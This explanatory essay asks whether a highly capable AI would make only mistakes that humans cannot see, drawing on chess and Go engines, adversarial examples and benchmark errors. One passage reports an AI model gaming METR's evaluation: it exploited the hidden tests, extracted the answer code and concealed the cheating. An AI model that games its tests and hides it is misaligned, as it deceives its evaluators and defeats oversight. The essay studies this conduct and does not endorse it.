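# Would a human-level or superhuman AI make only mistakes that humans cannot see?

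## The claim and the chess comparison behind it

Chess engines have outplayed the best humans for decades. They still make mistakes, since they lose games to one another, but a person usually cannot tell where the losing engine went wrong. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect any very capable AI to make mistakes that people cannot see. Others expect such a system to keep failing visibly at some things that people find easy. Both groups draw on games, especially chess, because a game has a definite result and leaves a record of every move.

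Game 61 of the 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs, gives an idea of the experience. Stockfish, playing White from a balanced opening, lost to Leela Chess Zero. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *The TCEC15 Computer Chess Superfinal*, judged that Black had much better prospects early on. Yet at move 32 Stockfish still evaluated the position as 0.00, or equal, and a development version of Stockfish, running on 176 processor threads, had White ahead. Sadler could explain the general course of the game afterwards. With one wing blocked, the fight moved to the other, and White had to keep pieces at home to guard a weak pawn. But he did not name a losing move, and he understood why Leela gave up a pawn at move 43 only after studying the continuation it had predicted. This is not quite a case of an expert searching for the losing move and giving up, because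 Sadler was reviewing a match of a hundred games and might have found the move with a longer look.

Go offers a closer comparison of human and machine judgement. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, the professional player Fan, helped by the world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, goes through a game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against itself. After about 80 moves the two champions called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour, while AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at 51.5%. By move 106 the estimate favoured Black at 56%, and soon after move 139, which Fan marks as the point of no return, it favoured White at 65%. The three men spent hours on a single exchange at move 136 and reversed their opinion of it twice. They had much less trouble judging White's move 126, which lost territory for no visible gain and which Fan writes "must be called a mistake". Even that verdict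 is open to some doubt, because Black's estimated chances fell from 56% to 53% over the stretch including that move, and White went on to win.

A visible mistake is one that a competent human can recognise unaided from the decision and its context. An inaccessible mistake is one that no human could recognise unaided, even after careful study.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine's evaluation gives a position a number, positive when White stands better and negative when Black does. Its search looks ahead. Stockfish's developers explain that the program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each reply to that, and applies the evaluation to the positions where the lines stop. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, a procedure called minimax. After finishing at one depth, it starts again one half-move deeper, for as long as the clock allows.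 If the search covered every line, it would find every forced checkmate within its depth. A forced checkmate in five moves, for example, would always turn up at depth nine, since the winner makes five moves and the loser four.

Chess has too many moves for a complete search to go deep. With 30 legal moves at each turn, eight half-moves already make 30^8, or about 656 billion, lines. The Stockfish developers put the realistic limit of a complete search at depth 8, maybe 10. Engines therefore prune: they drop unpromising moves early and return to them only at greater depth, if at all. At high depths Stockfish 15.1 follows about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, so a search to depth 50 covers roughly 1.5^50, or 640 million, positions, about a thousandth of the count at depth 8 without pruning. Because the program discards more than 90% of the moves, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate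 that a slower but complete search would have found.

A chess engine's search horizon is the depth beyond which it stops calculating and must rely on its evaluation. Dana Mackenzie, a chess writer, illustrated this with a game that Stockfish lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero. At move 30 AlphaZero gave up a bishop. Mackenzie put the position into Rybka, an older engine, which rated it level after looking 16 half-moves ahead. He then moved forward through the game and ran Rybka again, and a modest advantage for White, 0.40 of a pawn, appeared only at a point about 31 half-moves after the sacrifice. He guesses that this was also past Stockfish's horizon at a minute per move. He calls Stockfish's move before the sacrifice "evidently" a mistake, and cites AlphaZero's reply as the evidence.

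AlphaZero and Leela learned to evaluate positions through self-play. Each program starts with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that suggests moves and estimates the result, at first almost at random. The program plays against itself and adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its suggestions closer to the moves its search selected. It repeats this with the improved network over millions of games. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, as having become "its own teacher". A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), after three days of training it beat an older version by 100 games to none.

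A program trained in this way need not share human habits, so its play is hard to judge. Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Go player from the Western world, told Nextgov that other players had mostly given up explaining AlphaGo's openings because it was so hard to attach a story to them. He also suspected that the program was still weaker than people in a few joseki, the local sequences that players have analysed and memorised over generations. He could not easily check, because both copies of AlphaGo seemed to avoid them.

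When few pieces remain in a chess game, this guesswork is unnecessary, because a database called a tablebase gives the exact result of every such position under perfect play. Programmers build tablebases by working backwards from the final positions. The tables that the development version of Stockfish used in 2019 covered positions with up to seven pieces. Stockfish reports 200.00 for a position that the tablebase lists as won, and 199.50 when it has found a forced route to such a position in 25 moves. Anyone can look up whether a move in a tablebase position threw away a win. In other positions, people usually check moves with a stronger engine or a longer search, and either can be wrong.

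### How far ahead the engines are

The Elo system turns results into ratings, and differences between ratings back into predictions. If the opponent's rating is higher by d points, a player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

expected score = 1/(1+10^(d/400)).

The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish an Elo rating of 3700 and puts the human record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. With that 818-point gap, Carlsen's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), which is about 1/112, or 0.9%. He would score roughly one point in 112 games, most likely from two draws.

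That figure is much less exact than it looks. Engines and humans are rated in separate pools that rarely play each other. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to establish the program's rating on the human scale, because somebody would have to play it long enough to get at least a few draws and wins. Some lists have put Stockfish above 4000, which would cut Carlsen's expected score to less than 0.2%, while a rating of 3600 would raise it to 1.6%. Larry Kaufman adds in *elo ratings in stockfish* that engine ratings are known to overstate differences in human terms. If so, Carlsen's true expected score is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

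Handicap games measure the gap more directly. The Spectator reported that a version of Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, by 14 to 2 in online blitz games that Leela started without one of its knights. Whatever the exact size of the gap, the engine is clearly stronger.

A chess engine's rating summarises its results over many games. A high rating can therefore show that the engine is superhuman on average (better than the best humans across the positions that usually arise) without showing that it is superhuman throughout (at least as good as the best humans in every position). An engine might misjudge one rare kind of position so badly that a beginner would notice, and still lose almost no rating points.

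### Versions of the claim

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the claim for chess. It tells ordinary players, meaning anyone who is not a grandmaster with hours to think, that a modern chess program "will not make any mistake that you can understand as a mistake". The entry calls the program efficient relative to such a player, which means that within chess it never makes a real error that the player can systematically predict in advance. An ordinary player who sees the program make an unexpected move should therefore conclude that the move is better than it looks, or that the expected one was worse. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* also treats a surprising move as information about the position. It adds that people who cannot predict Stockfish's moves can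 still easily predict that it will win.

Grandmasters' reactions to engine games lend the rule some support. Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, said that computers play what they calculate to be best "even if it looks absurd". In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler describes two developing moves by Leela for which the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen said he would have told off a beginner. Sadler found that they gave Black no counterplay and led to a strong position for Leela. In another game, Leela exchanged its best bishop, a move Sadler thought "no normal human player would ever consider". The exchange disappointed commentators who were hoping for an attack on the king, but Leela won. If strong players want to correct moves like these, a weaker player's sense that an engine has blundered is very little evidence that it has.

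The same Arbital entry concedes that modern chess programs are not yet so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever, and that nobody automatically dismisses the idea that a human has found a better move. The strong statement therefore applies to ordinary players but not to the best humans. Arbital uses the unqualified word "efficient" only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity and across all domains, and such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent. The entry uses chess as a metaphor for that agent, though the example covers only one domain and an ordinary human player.

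The same sentence about chess can express several claims that need different evidence. One is that a very capable AI would make *only* mistakes that humans cannot see, and another is that it would make *mostly* such mistakes. A single well-documented visible mistake refutes the "only" claim. Testing the "mostly" claim requires counting both kinds of mistake, and counting those that no human can see requires a judge better than the system under test. A stronger engine can often fill that role in chess, but there may be no such judge for the most capable system in another field.

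Which humans are looking matters just as much. A grandmaster may easily see errors that a novice cannot, and a group of grandmasters with a month to study might find errors that one of them would miss during a game. To count as inaccessible, a mistake must be one that humanity as a whole could not see even with time to study, which is a much harder condition to satisfy than the one in Arbital's sentence about the ordinary player.

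A human can understand some engine mistakes very well after a machine has located them. In 2021 Leela, rated around 3600, blundered against Stockfish by moving its king to a vulnerable square and then overlooking a knight sacrifice. Sadler (2021), in *Anatomy of a blunder*, reconstructed the blunder by running Leela on his own computer, where its search spent 98.9% of its effort on the king move and 0.1% on the alternative that Stockfish preferred. Two moves later in the actual game, Leela took 10 seconds over the fatal reply, and Sadler estimates that 50 seconds to a minute would probably have revealed the sacrifice. He describes the errors as tunnel vision and then haste, which any club player would understand. But he also had Stockfish's evaluation, which climbed as Leela went wrong, to show him where to look, so the case leaves open whether anyone would have spotted the mistakes without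 that help.

The claim also covers much more than chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can practise exactly the game it will later play. Most of what people do is not like that, so what holds in chess may not hold elsewhere. The system's strength matters too, because the chess comparison involves a program rated several hundred points above the world champion. A human-level AI, one about as good as competent people at a given kind of work, has no such margin over them, so chess gives little reason to think that they would miss its mistakes.

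The counterclaim is that an AI can be very strong on average and still make mistakes that anyone can see. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* supports this with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side's defence cannot be broken. Stockfish can rate a fortress as winning when, according to the essay, people who have just learnt the game can see that it is a draw. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs. The counterclaim does not imply that such systems are weak or harmless. The Stockfish essay stresses that the program still crushes every human, and predicts that an AI could likewise have obvious gaps and win a struggle for control of the future.

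A milder view is easy to confuse with the counterclaim. *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* argues that people can usually understand what superhuman programs do, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superhuman chess program's understanding of the game still mostly reflects the concepts human experts use. Both may be right even if people can't see any of the programs' mistakes. Familiar concepts help a person follow an explanation of an error, as with Leela's king move, but a player can know every concept involved and still not calculate far enough to find the error.

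The two positions overlap a good deal when stated carefully. A chess engine could make a thousand errors that no human would ever find and also misjudge a fortress that a beginner assesses correctly. The engine would then not be making only mistakes that humans cannot see, but most of its mistakes could still be of that kind.

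## What counts as a mistake, and what makes one visible

People need to agree that something is a mistake before they can argue about whether it is visible. In chess they often can agree, because the game has an exact standard of error. Chess has no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. Game theorists call that result the position's minimax value. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a blunder as a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it. For example, a move that turns a forced win into a draw is a blunder, and so is a move that turns a draw into a loss.

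Under this definition, a player in a lost position cannot blunder, because the result cannot get any worse. Anderson and colleagues therefore exclude such positions from their data. But a spectator would still call it a mistake to allow checkmate on the next move when another move would have made the opponent find thirty accurate replies in a row.

### Perfect play and expected score

The definition also treats all drawing moves as equal, although some set the opponent much harder problems than others. Suppose that a position is a draw with perfect play, and that moves A and B both keep the draw. Against the opponent at the board, A wins 30% of games and draws the rest, while B wins 5% and draws the rest. The expected scores are

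A: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × ½ = 0.65

B: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × ½ = 0.525.

Neither move is a mistake by the standard of perfect play, but B lowers the expected score against a fallible opponent by an eighth of a point, so it is a mistake by that standard. Anderson and colleagues mention this "softer" notion of a blunder but use perfect play as the standard in their own work.

The two standards can also contradict each other. Another move, C, loses by force, but only if the opponent finds a very difficult reply, which this opponent does in 15% of games. C wins 60% of all games and draws 25%.

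| Move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected score | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.65 | Draw |
| B | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.525 | Draw |
| C | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.725 | Loss |

C is the only one of the three moves that is a blunder against perfect play, but it has the highest expected score. *Giraffe* (2015), an account of a chess program that learned through deep reinforcement learning, describes this kind of choice between two moves, where one is better unless the opponent sees an extremely complicated reply. Strong players and programs usually assume that their opponent plays as well as they do, so they avoid C. That assumption may be poor against a much weaker opponent.

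An observer who thinks an engine has blundered may therefore be using a different standard from the engine's developers. An engine that trades pieces against a beginner until neither side has a real chance of winning has made no mistake by the standard of perfect play. A club player who says it should have kept more pieces on the board is also right, because the beginner would probably have made a mistake.

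Mistakes are even harder to identify when information is hidden, because whether a poker bet was good depends partly on what the opponent believes about the bettor's cards. Some errors are still obvious. A player who folds when staying in the hand costs nothing gives up a chance to win. Game theorists call an action dominated if some alternative does better whatever the opponent does. Human play in large games with hidden information probably contains many mistakes but very few dominated actions, so *Mistakes in Games* (2019) proposes a broader concept of a mistake for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

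### How engines score human errors

Tablebases give the minimax value only when few pieces remain. Anderson and colleagues used them to judge 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by some of the world's strongest players, all in positions with at most six pieces. For positions with more pieces, researchers have to rely on engines, and they have used engine evaluations to measure error in several ways.

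Regan (2016), in *Four Data Science Curveballs*, counts how often a player chose the engine's first move. He also averages the difference in value between the engine's first choice and the move played, scaled to allow for how lopsided the position already was. Engines usually express values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and many people simply average the centipawns a player loses per move, without scaling. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, says the main weakness of such measures is that the same loss means very different things in a winning position and a level one. A player who goes from nine pawns ahead to six ahead loses 300 centipawns and will almost certainly still win, while a player who goes from one pawn ahead to two behind loses the same amount and has probably lost the game.

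*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) avoids this by converting centipawns into chances of winning. For each Stockfish value, the paper measures how often human players won from positions with that value. It counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. This is closer to the standard of expected score, since it uses the results of fallible people, but it still cannot separate move A from move B in the example above. If Stockfish gives both resulting positions the value 0.00, the conversion assigns them the same chance of winning.

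Ismail adds up the expected points that a player's moves lose over a game, so a total of 1.0 equals the loss of one game. In elite tournaments and championship matches, the average was 0.66 for Magnus Carlsen, 0.71 for Garry Kasparov and 0.75 for Bobby Fischer. But the three are level on a second score that also takes game results into account. Ismail suggests that Fischer's departures from the engine's choices led his opponents to make more errors. If so, some of the moves counted as errors by the engine's standard were good ones against people.

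All of these measures assume that the engine judges moves more accurately than the player. Anderson and colleagues warn that even this does not give a firm standard, because an engine may rate one move above another although both lead to the same result, with best play and in practice. The assumption fails when the player is itself a top engine. The best version of Stockfish in Ismail's data had a measured loss of −0.29 points per game, but a true loss cannot be negative, because no move can improve on perfect play. Ismail takes this to mean that Stockfish was stronger than the engines evaluating it. A weaker engine can underrate a strong move and then raise its evaluation once the move is played, which is recorded as a negative loss. The measured loss is therefore very weak evidence of how many mistakes Stockfish made, and tests of engines against tablebases are more informative.

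### Whose aims, outside games

Most tasks that people give AI systems have no minimax value. A system may fail by its own aims, if it has any, when it tries and fails to bring something about. It may fail by its training objective, the score that training adjusted it to raise. It may also score well but fail by its designers' intention, what they hoped to get when they chose the score.

These can differ widely in practice. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is the estimated time people would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not the length of time the model can keep running.

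The model cheated on some tasks. METR defines cheating as improving one's result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives about 71 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

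The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each calculation. The cheating succeeded under the tests' scoring but failed to do what METR intended. The model's own aims are harder to establish. It made a mistake if it was trying to solve the problem and went wrong, but not if it was only trying to pass the tests. METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, which fits deliberate cheating better than a misunderstanding, but also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The first attack on the Go program KataGo led to a similar dispute, over which scoring rules should decide the winner.

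Even if the cheating counts as a failure, how easily people can see it depends on what they check. A programmer who reads a submission may well notice an exploit in it, but a manager who sees only that the tests passed has no reason to suspect one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that "human-level", the standard people often fall back on, is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled measure. Critics revise the benchmark as soon as machines reach it, and there is no neutral way to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Every intelligent system, including a human, finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. They suggest that judging a language model by what humans happen to find easy may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming a person for being helpless in the sea.

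This is a good objection to judging a system's general intelligence from one failure, but a much weaker reason to excuse the failure. A system that miscounts the chairs in a photograph has given a wrong answer, whether or not counting chairs is a fair test of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves describe such failures as errors.

### Altered images

Researchers have had a longer argument about whether the apparent mistakes of image classifiers are really mistakes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a neural network that labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers added faint noise calculated to mislead it, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. This was an adversarial attack, a deliberate search for inputs that make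 a system fail.

At first sight the network simply broke down. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is a number f(x) that a network can compute from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct label:

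average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0.

A feature can meet the first condition but not the second. Such a feature helps the network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its sign with a change that people do not notice.

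To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary pictures from ten classes and altered each one slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so a picture that any person would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. It classified about 63% of them correctly, whereas guessing would have given 10%. The visible content of the training pictures had no connection with their labels, so the new network must have learned features from the alterations that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

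A network that uses these features is therefore not making a mistake by the standard of its training objective, which rewards accuracy and does not limit the network to features that people use. But at least some attacks seem to exploit plain defects instead. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes alterations that fooled a network without containing such features. A second network trained on the altered pictures learned nothing that helped with ordinary ones.

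The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) considers the remaining cases in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. He accepts that networks may detect features that are useful for prediction but that humans cannot understand, and asks whether these features are real patterns that scientists could investigate or artefacts of the way such networks process their input. Success at prediction does not settle this, because artefacts can be predictive too. For example, the rings of a lens flare in a photograph are produced by the camera lens, but they are a good guide to where the sun was.

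For the altered panda itself, I would say, the answer matters less than it seems.

The noise did not change the animal, so "gibbon" is the wrong answer to what the picture shows, even if it is based on a real feature. The question is more serious for unaltered pictures, where a network might detect a real pattern that people miss and give a correct answer that looks wrong to everyone.

### Rules and cases nobody has met

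Saul Kripke (1982) raised the general form of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

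Her habits do not settle which of her answers are mistakes, because a description of everything she would answer includes her miscalculations. Kripke makes the same point about machines. Gears slip and wires melt, so a calculator's behaviour alone does not show which of its outputs are malfunctions. That depends on the program its designer had in mind. The designers' intentions help less with a neural network, because its designers supplied a finite set of examples instead of writing out a rule, and many different rules fit any such set.

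Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, replies that correctness depends on a community. We say that someone has followed the rule for addition when her answers agree with ours. This works well for visible mistakes but badly for inaccessible ones, because the community has nothing to compare an answer with if no human can check it. Chess suggests a partial solution. Players agree on how the pieces move, and those rules fix the minimax value even of positions that nobody has examined. A sceptic would ask what fixes the rules in new positions, but in practice players do not disagree about how a bishop moves.

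Ruth Millikan (1990) gives a different reply in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. A male hoverfly turns in flight to intercept passing females. Many formulas fit the turns hoverflies have made so far, but only one explains why those turns led to offspring, and Millikan takes that to be the rule the fly is supposed to follow. A fly can therefore break its rule without anyone noticing. Applied to a trained network, the account would allow for mistakes that no human can recognise, but what counts as a mistake would depend on what training selected for. If training had rewarded a model for passing tests by any means, cheating would not be a mistake on this account.

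We can mark 68 + 57 = 5 as wrong without refuting the sceptic, because people settled long ago what they want from addition. The problem matters when a system meets a kind of case that its designers never considered, because they may have no intention for the system to violate.

### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes everyone agrees on the standard, but the people applying it make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model is given a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

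OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a working solution failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine while its tests covered three, and models often failed because they fixed only the fault described.

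OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so flaws are probably rarer in the other 362, but the 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit also found misleading successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI recommended using another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to NeuronFeed, a technology news site, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

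Errors have also turned up in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the original total must have been 350.

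Until then, a model could have answered one of these problems correctly and lost the point. Anyone comparing its answer with the key would have blamed the model for a mistake in the problem. Experts had vetted the problems and missed these human errors, though people could evidently confirm them once the review showed them where to look. A count of visible machine mistakes should therefore include only those that someone has checked against more than an answer key.

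### Four degrees of visibility

Real mistakes differ in how visible they are to humans. The most visible are *predictable in advance*, meaning that someone can tell before the system acts that it will go wrong, and roughly how. Efficiency relative to humans rules out only mistakes that humans can predict systematically, so an efficient system could still make an occasional error that everyone recognises afterwards.

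Human errors at chess are fairly predictable as a matter of statistics. Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or remaining time did. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, and a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

chance of a blunder = b / (c(n − b) + b).

This simple model roughly fits the data with c at about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for the elite players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the predicted chance of blundering is 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players. When 90% are blunders, the chances rise to 38% and 8%. More skilled players usually blunder less, though in several common positions the stronger amateurs blundered more often than the weaker ones.

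It is hard to predict from a chess program's playing strength where it will make mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search, then compared its moves with those of human players of different strengths. The weakened versions matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. For players of almost every level, the strongest versions matched best, although they played far better than the people they were supposed to resemble. Maia, a program that learned from human games, matched more than half. A program that gets the same results as a club player may therefore make mistakes in quite different positions, which people cannot predict from their experience with club players.

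Other mistakes are *recognisable on sight*, though sometimes only after some thought. Nobody foresaw that the player would put the queen where a pawn could take it for nothing, but any competent player who looks at the board can see that the move was a mistake. Someone may also be able to predict an error without being able to recognise it. For example, they may know that an engine tends to misjudge blocked positions but be unable to say which of its moves was the bad one.

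A mistake is *recognisable once explained* if people miss it at first but understand it when someone shows them what was wrong. Leela's king move against Stockfish may be of this kind. People often seem to need the explanation because seeing the mistake takes deep calculation. Regan compared positions where the engine's best move looked about equally good at every search depth with positions where its value rose steeply as the search deepened. Players rated 2700 or more found the best move about 70% of the time in the first kind of position but only 30% in the second. They could presumably have followed the longer lines if someone had played them out. It is hard to establish whether such a mistake is also inaccessible.

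The least visible mistakes are *known only by their outcome*. Some forced wins in chess with seven pieces on the board take more than 500 moves. A tablebase can show that a particular king move turned such a win into a draw, but the only reason it gives is a long list of moves, which people may be unable to make sense of. The tablebase's verdict is certain, but outside games a bad outcome is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. A doctor who loses one patient may have chosen the best treatment available. To show that an AI system was giving bad medical advice for reasons that no doctor could follow, researchers would have to compare the results of many similar cases, and a mistake made only once might never be found.

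## The argument that visible mistakes disappear

If a person can see an error, a system that reasons at least as well should also be able to see it, and fix it before anyone else notices. This is the main reason to expect a very capable AI to make only mistakes that humans cannot see. Such a system would be efficient relative to humans in both its beliefs and its actions.

### Efficient beliefs and efficient choices

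Arbital calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to a person if the person cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors within some domain. The errors may still be large. For example, the person shouldn't expect even a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But they also shouldn't expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate itself.

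This is a condition on averages. Let x be the true value of some quantity and a the agent's estimate of it. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to a person if

average of (x − a) = 0

over every group of questions that the person can pick out before seeing the answers. It is not enough for the errors to cancel out over all questions together. If the agent's estimates are too low for small stars and too high for large ones, the overall average may be zero, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can pick out the small stars and predict the error.

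An agent can meet this condition and still be wrong every time. Suppose a person knows that an estimate is off by 10% but thinks it equally likely to be too low or too high. The error they expect is 0.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 10% = 0, so they have no reason to adjust the estimate. If they were 60% confident that it was too low, they would expect an error of 0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10% = 2%, and would raise the estimate by that much. When an agent is efficient, people never have good grounds for that 60% confidence.

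Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. Let U measure how well things turn out by the agent's own preferences, let s* be the strategy it chooses, and let s be any strategy the person can think of that uses the same options. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to the person if

expected U(s*) ≥ expected U(s).

Only the agent's own preferences matter for this condition. A machine that melted down a city's cars to make paperclips would meet it if paperclips were all it wanted and nobody could think of a way to make more.

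Arbital illustrates the condition with such a machine, an imaginary paperclip maximizer. Someone claims that the machine would follow strategy X, and a critic thinks of a strategy Y that should yield more paperclips. The critic should predict that the machine won't use X, but can't be confident that it will use Y, because it may find something better still. If it does use X, then either Y had a hidden flaw or X will yield more than anyone expected. The expectations in the formula are therefore the ones the critic should hold after learning what the machine chose. Before then, the critic may reasonably expect Y to do better than X.

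Efficiency is relative to someone. If Anyone Builds It's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* points out that Magnus Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most chess players but not relative to Stockfish. An amateur watching Carlsen lose to Stockfish knows that Carlsen has made mistakes, but should not expect to find better moves for him unaided. This takes more than a moderate advantage in skill, because a player who is only somewhat stronger than the amateur will usually win but will still make some blunders that the amateur recognizes.

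### The comparison with market prices

The term "efficient" comes from economics. The efficient market hypothesis, as these writers use it, holds that people can't reliably predict short-term changes in the prices of heavily traded assets. The prices don't have to be right. If Anyone Builds It suggests "inexploitable prices" would have been a better name, because people hear "efficient" and argue about whether markets are wise or just.

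Prices become hard to predict because people profit from predicting them. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a trader learns that it will be worth $110 in a month. She buys, which pushes the price up, and she has a reason to keep buying until it gets close to $110. Her trading removes the error she profited from. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he liked playing Super Mario Bros. The people who sold him the shares presumably knew about the game too, so the price probably already reflected its appeal.

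A long run of profits does not always show that someone has found an error in the prices. Arbital mentions people who make money steadily by selling options, and suggests that large losses will probably sometimes wipe out their gains. Suppose a strategy earns $1 in 99 months out of 100 and loses $99 in the other. Its average monthly profit is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $99 = 0, but someone who follows it for four years has a 62% chance of seeing only profits. People who think they have found a pattern in an AI's errors may similarly have been misled by a short record.

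Even markets do not fit the definition perfectly. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that friends of its writers made good money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect shares, and it claims only that people can't beat the market in most stocks most of the time. The definition of efficiency allows no such exceptions, so the best real example supports only a weaker claim.

The comparison is much less useful for choices. According to Arbital, asset markets have nothing like instrumental efficiency, because prices do not choose between strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get a nuclear plant design that no engineer could improve. Companies don't choose efficiently either. A company's share price often jumps when the company dismisses its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. The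 mistake persisted because those investors had no way to profit from correcting it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes large corporations as inefficient despite their efficient share prices.

An error in a share price tends to disappear because anyone who notices it can make money from trades that correct it. An AI system, like a company, may have no similar mechanism. One part of a neural network might contain information that would expose a mistake, while the part that produces the answer doesn't use it.

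### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument that visible mistakes disappear has five steps:

1. A person can see, by some line of reasoning, that a decision is an error.
2. The system can carry out any reasoning that a person can.
3. It would therefore carry out this reasoning and find the error.
4. It prefers not to make errors, so it would correct this one before acting.
5. It therefore never makes an error that a person can see.

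*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the idea with the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the air and dropping it like a meteor. Much of the audience can think of better plans, and a really intelligent villain would have thought of them too. In December 2024 the book's writers asked GPT-4o, a language model now well behind the best, whether Ultron could have used more effective methods, and it promptly produced a long list of them.

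That is fair evidence for step 2, at least for this kind of reasoning, but weak evidence for step 3. The model criticised the plan because the writers asked it to. A model that finds a flaw in someone else's plan on request may still produce a plan with the same flaw when nobody asks it to look for flaws.

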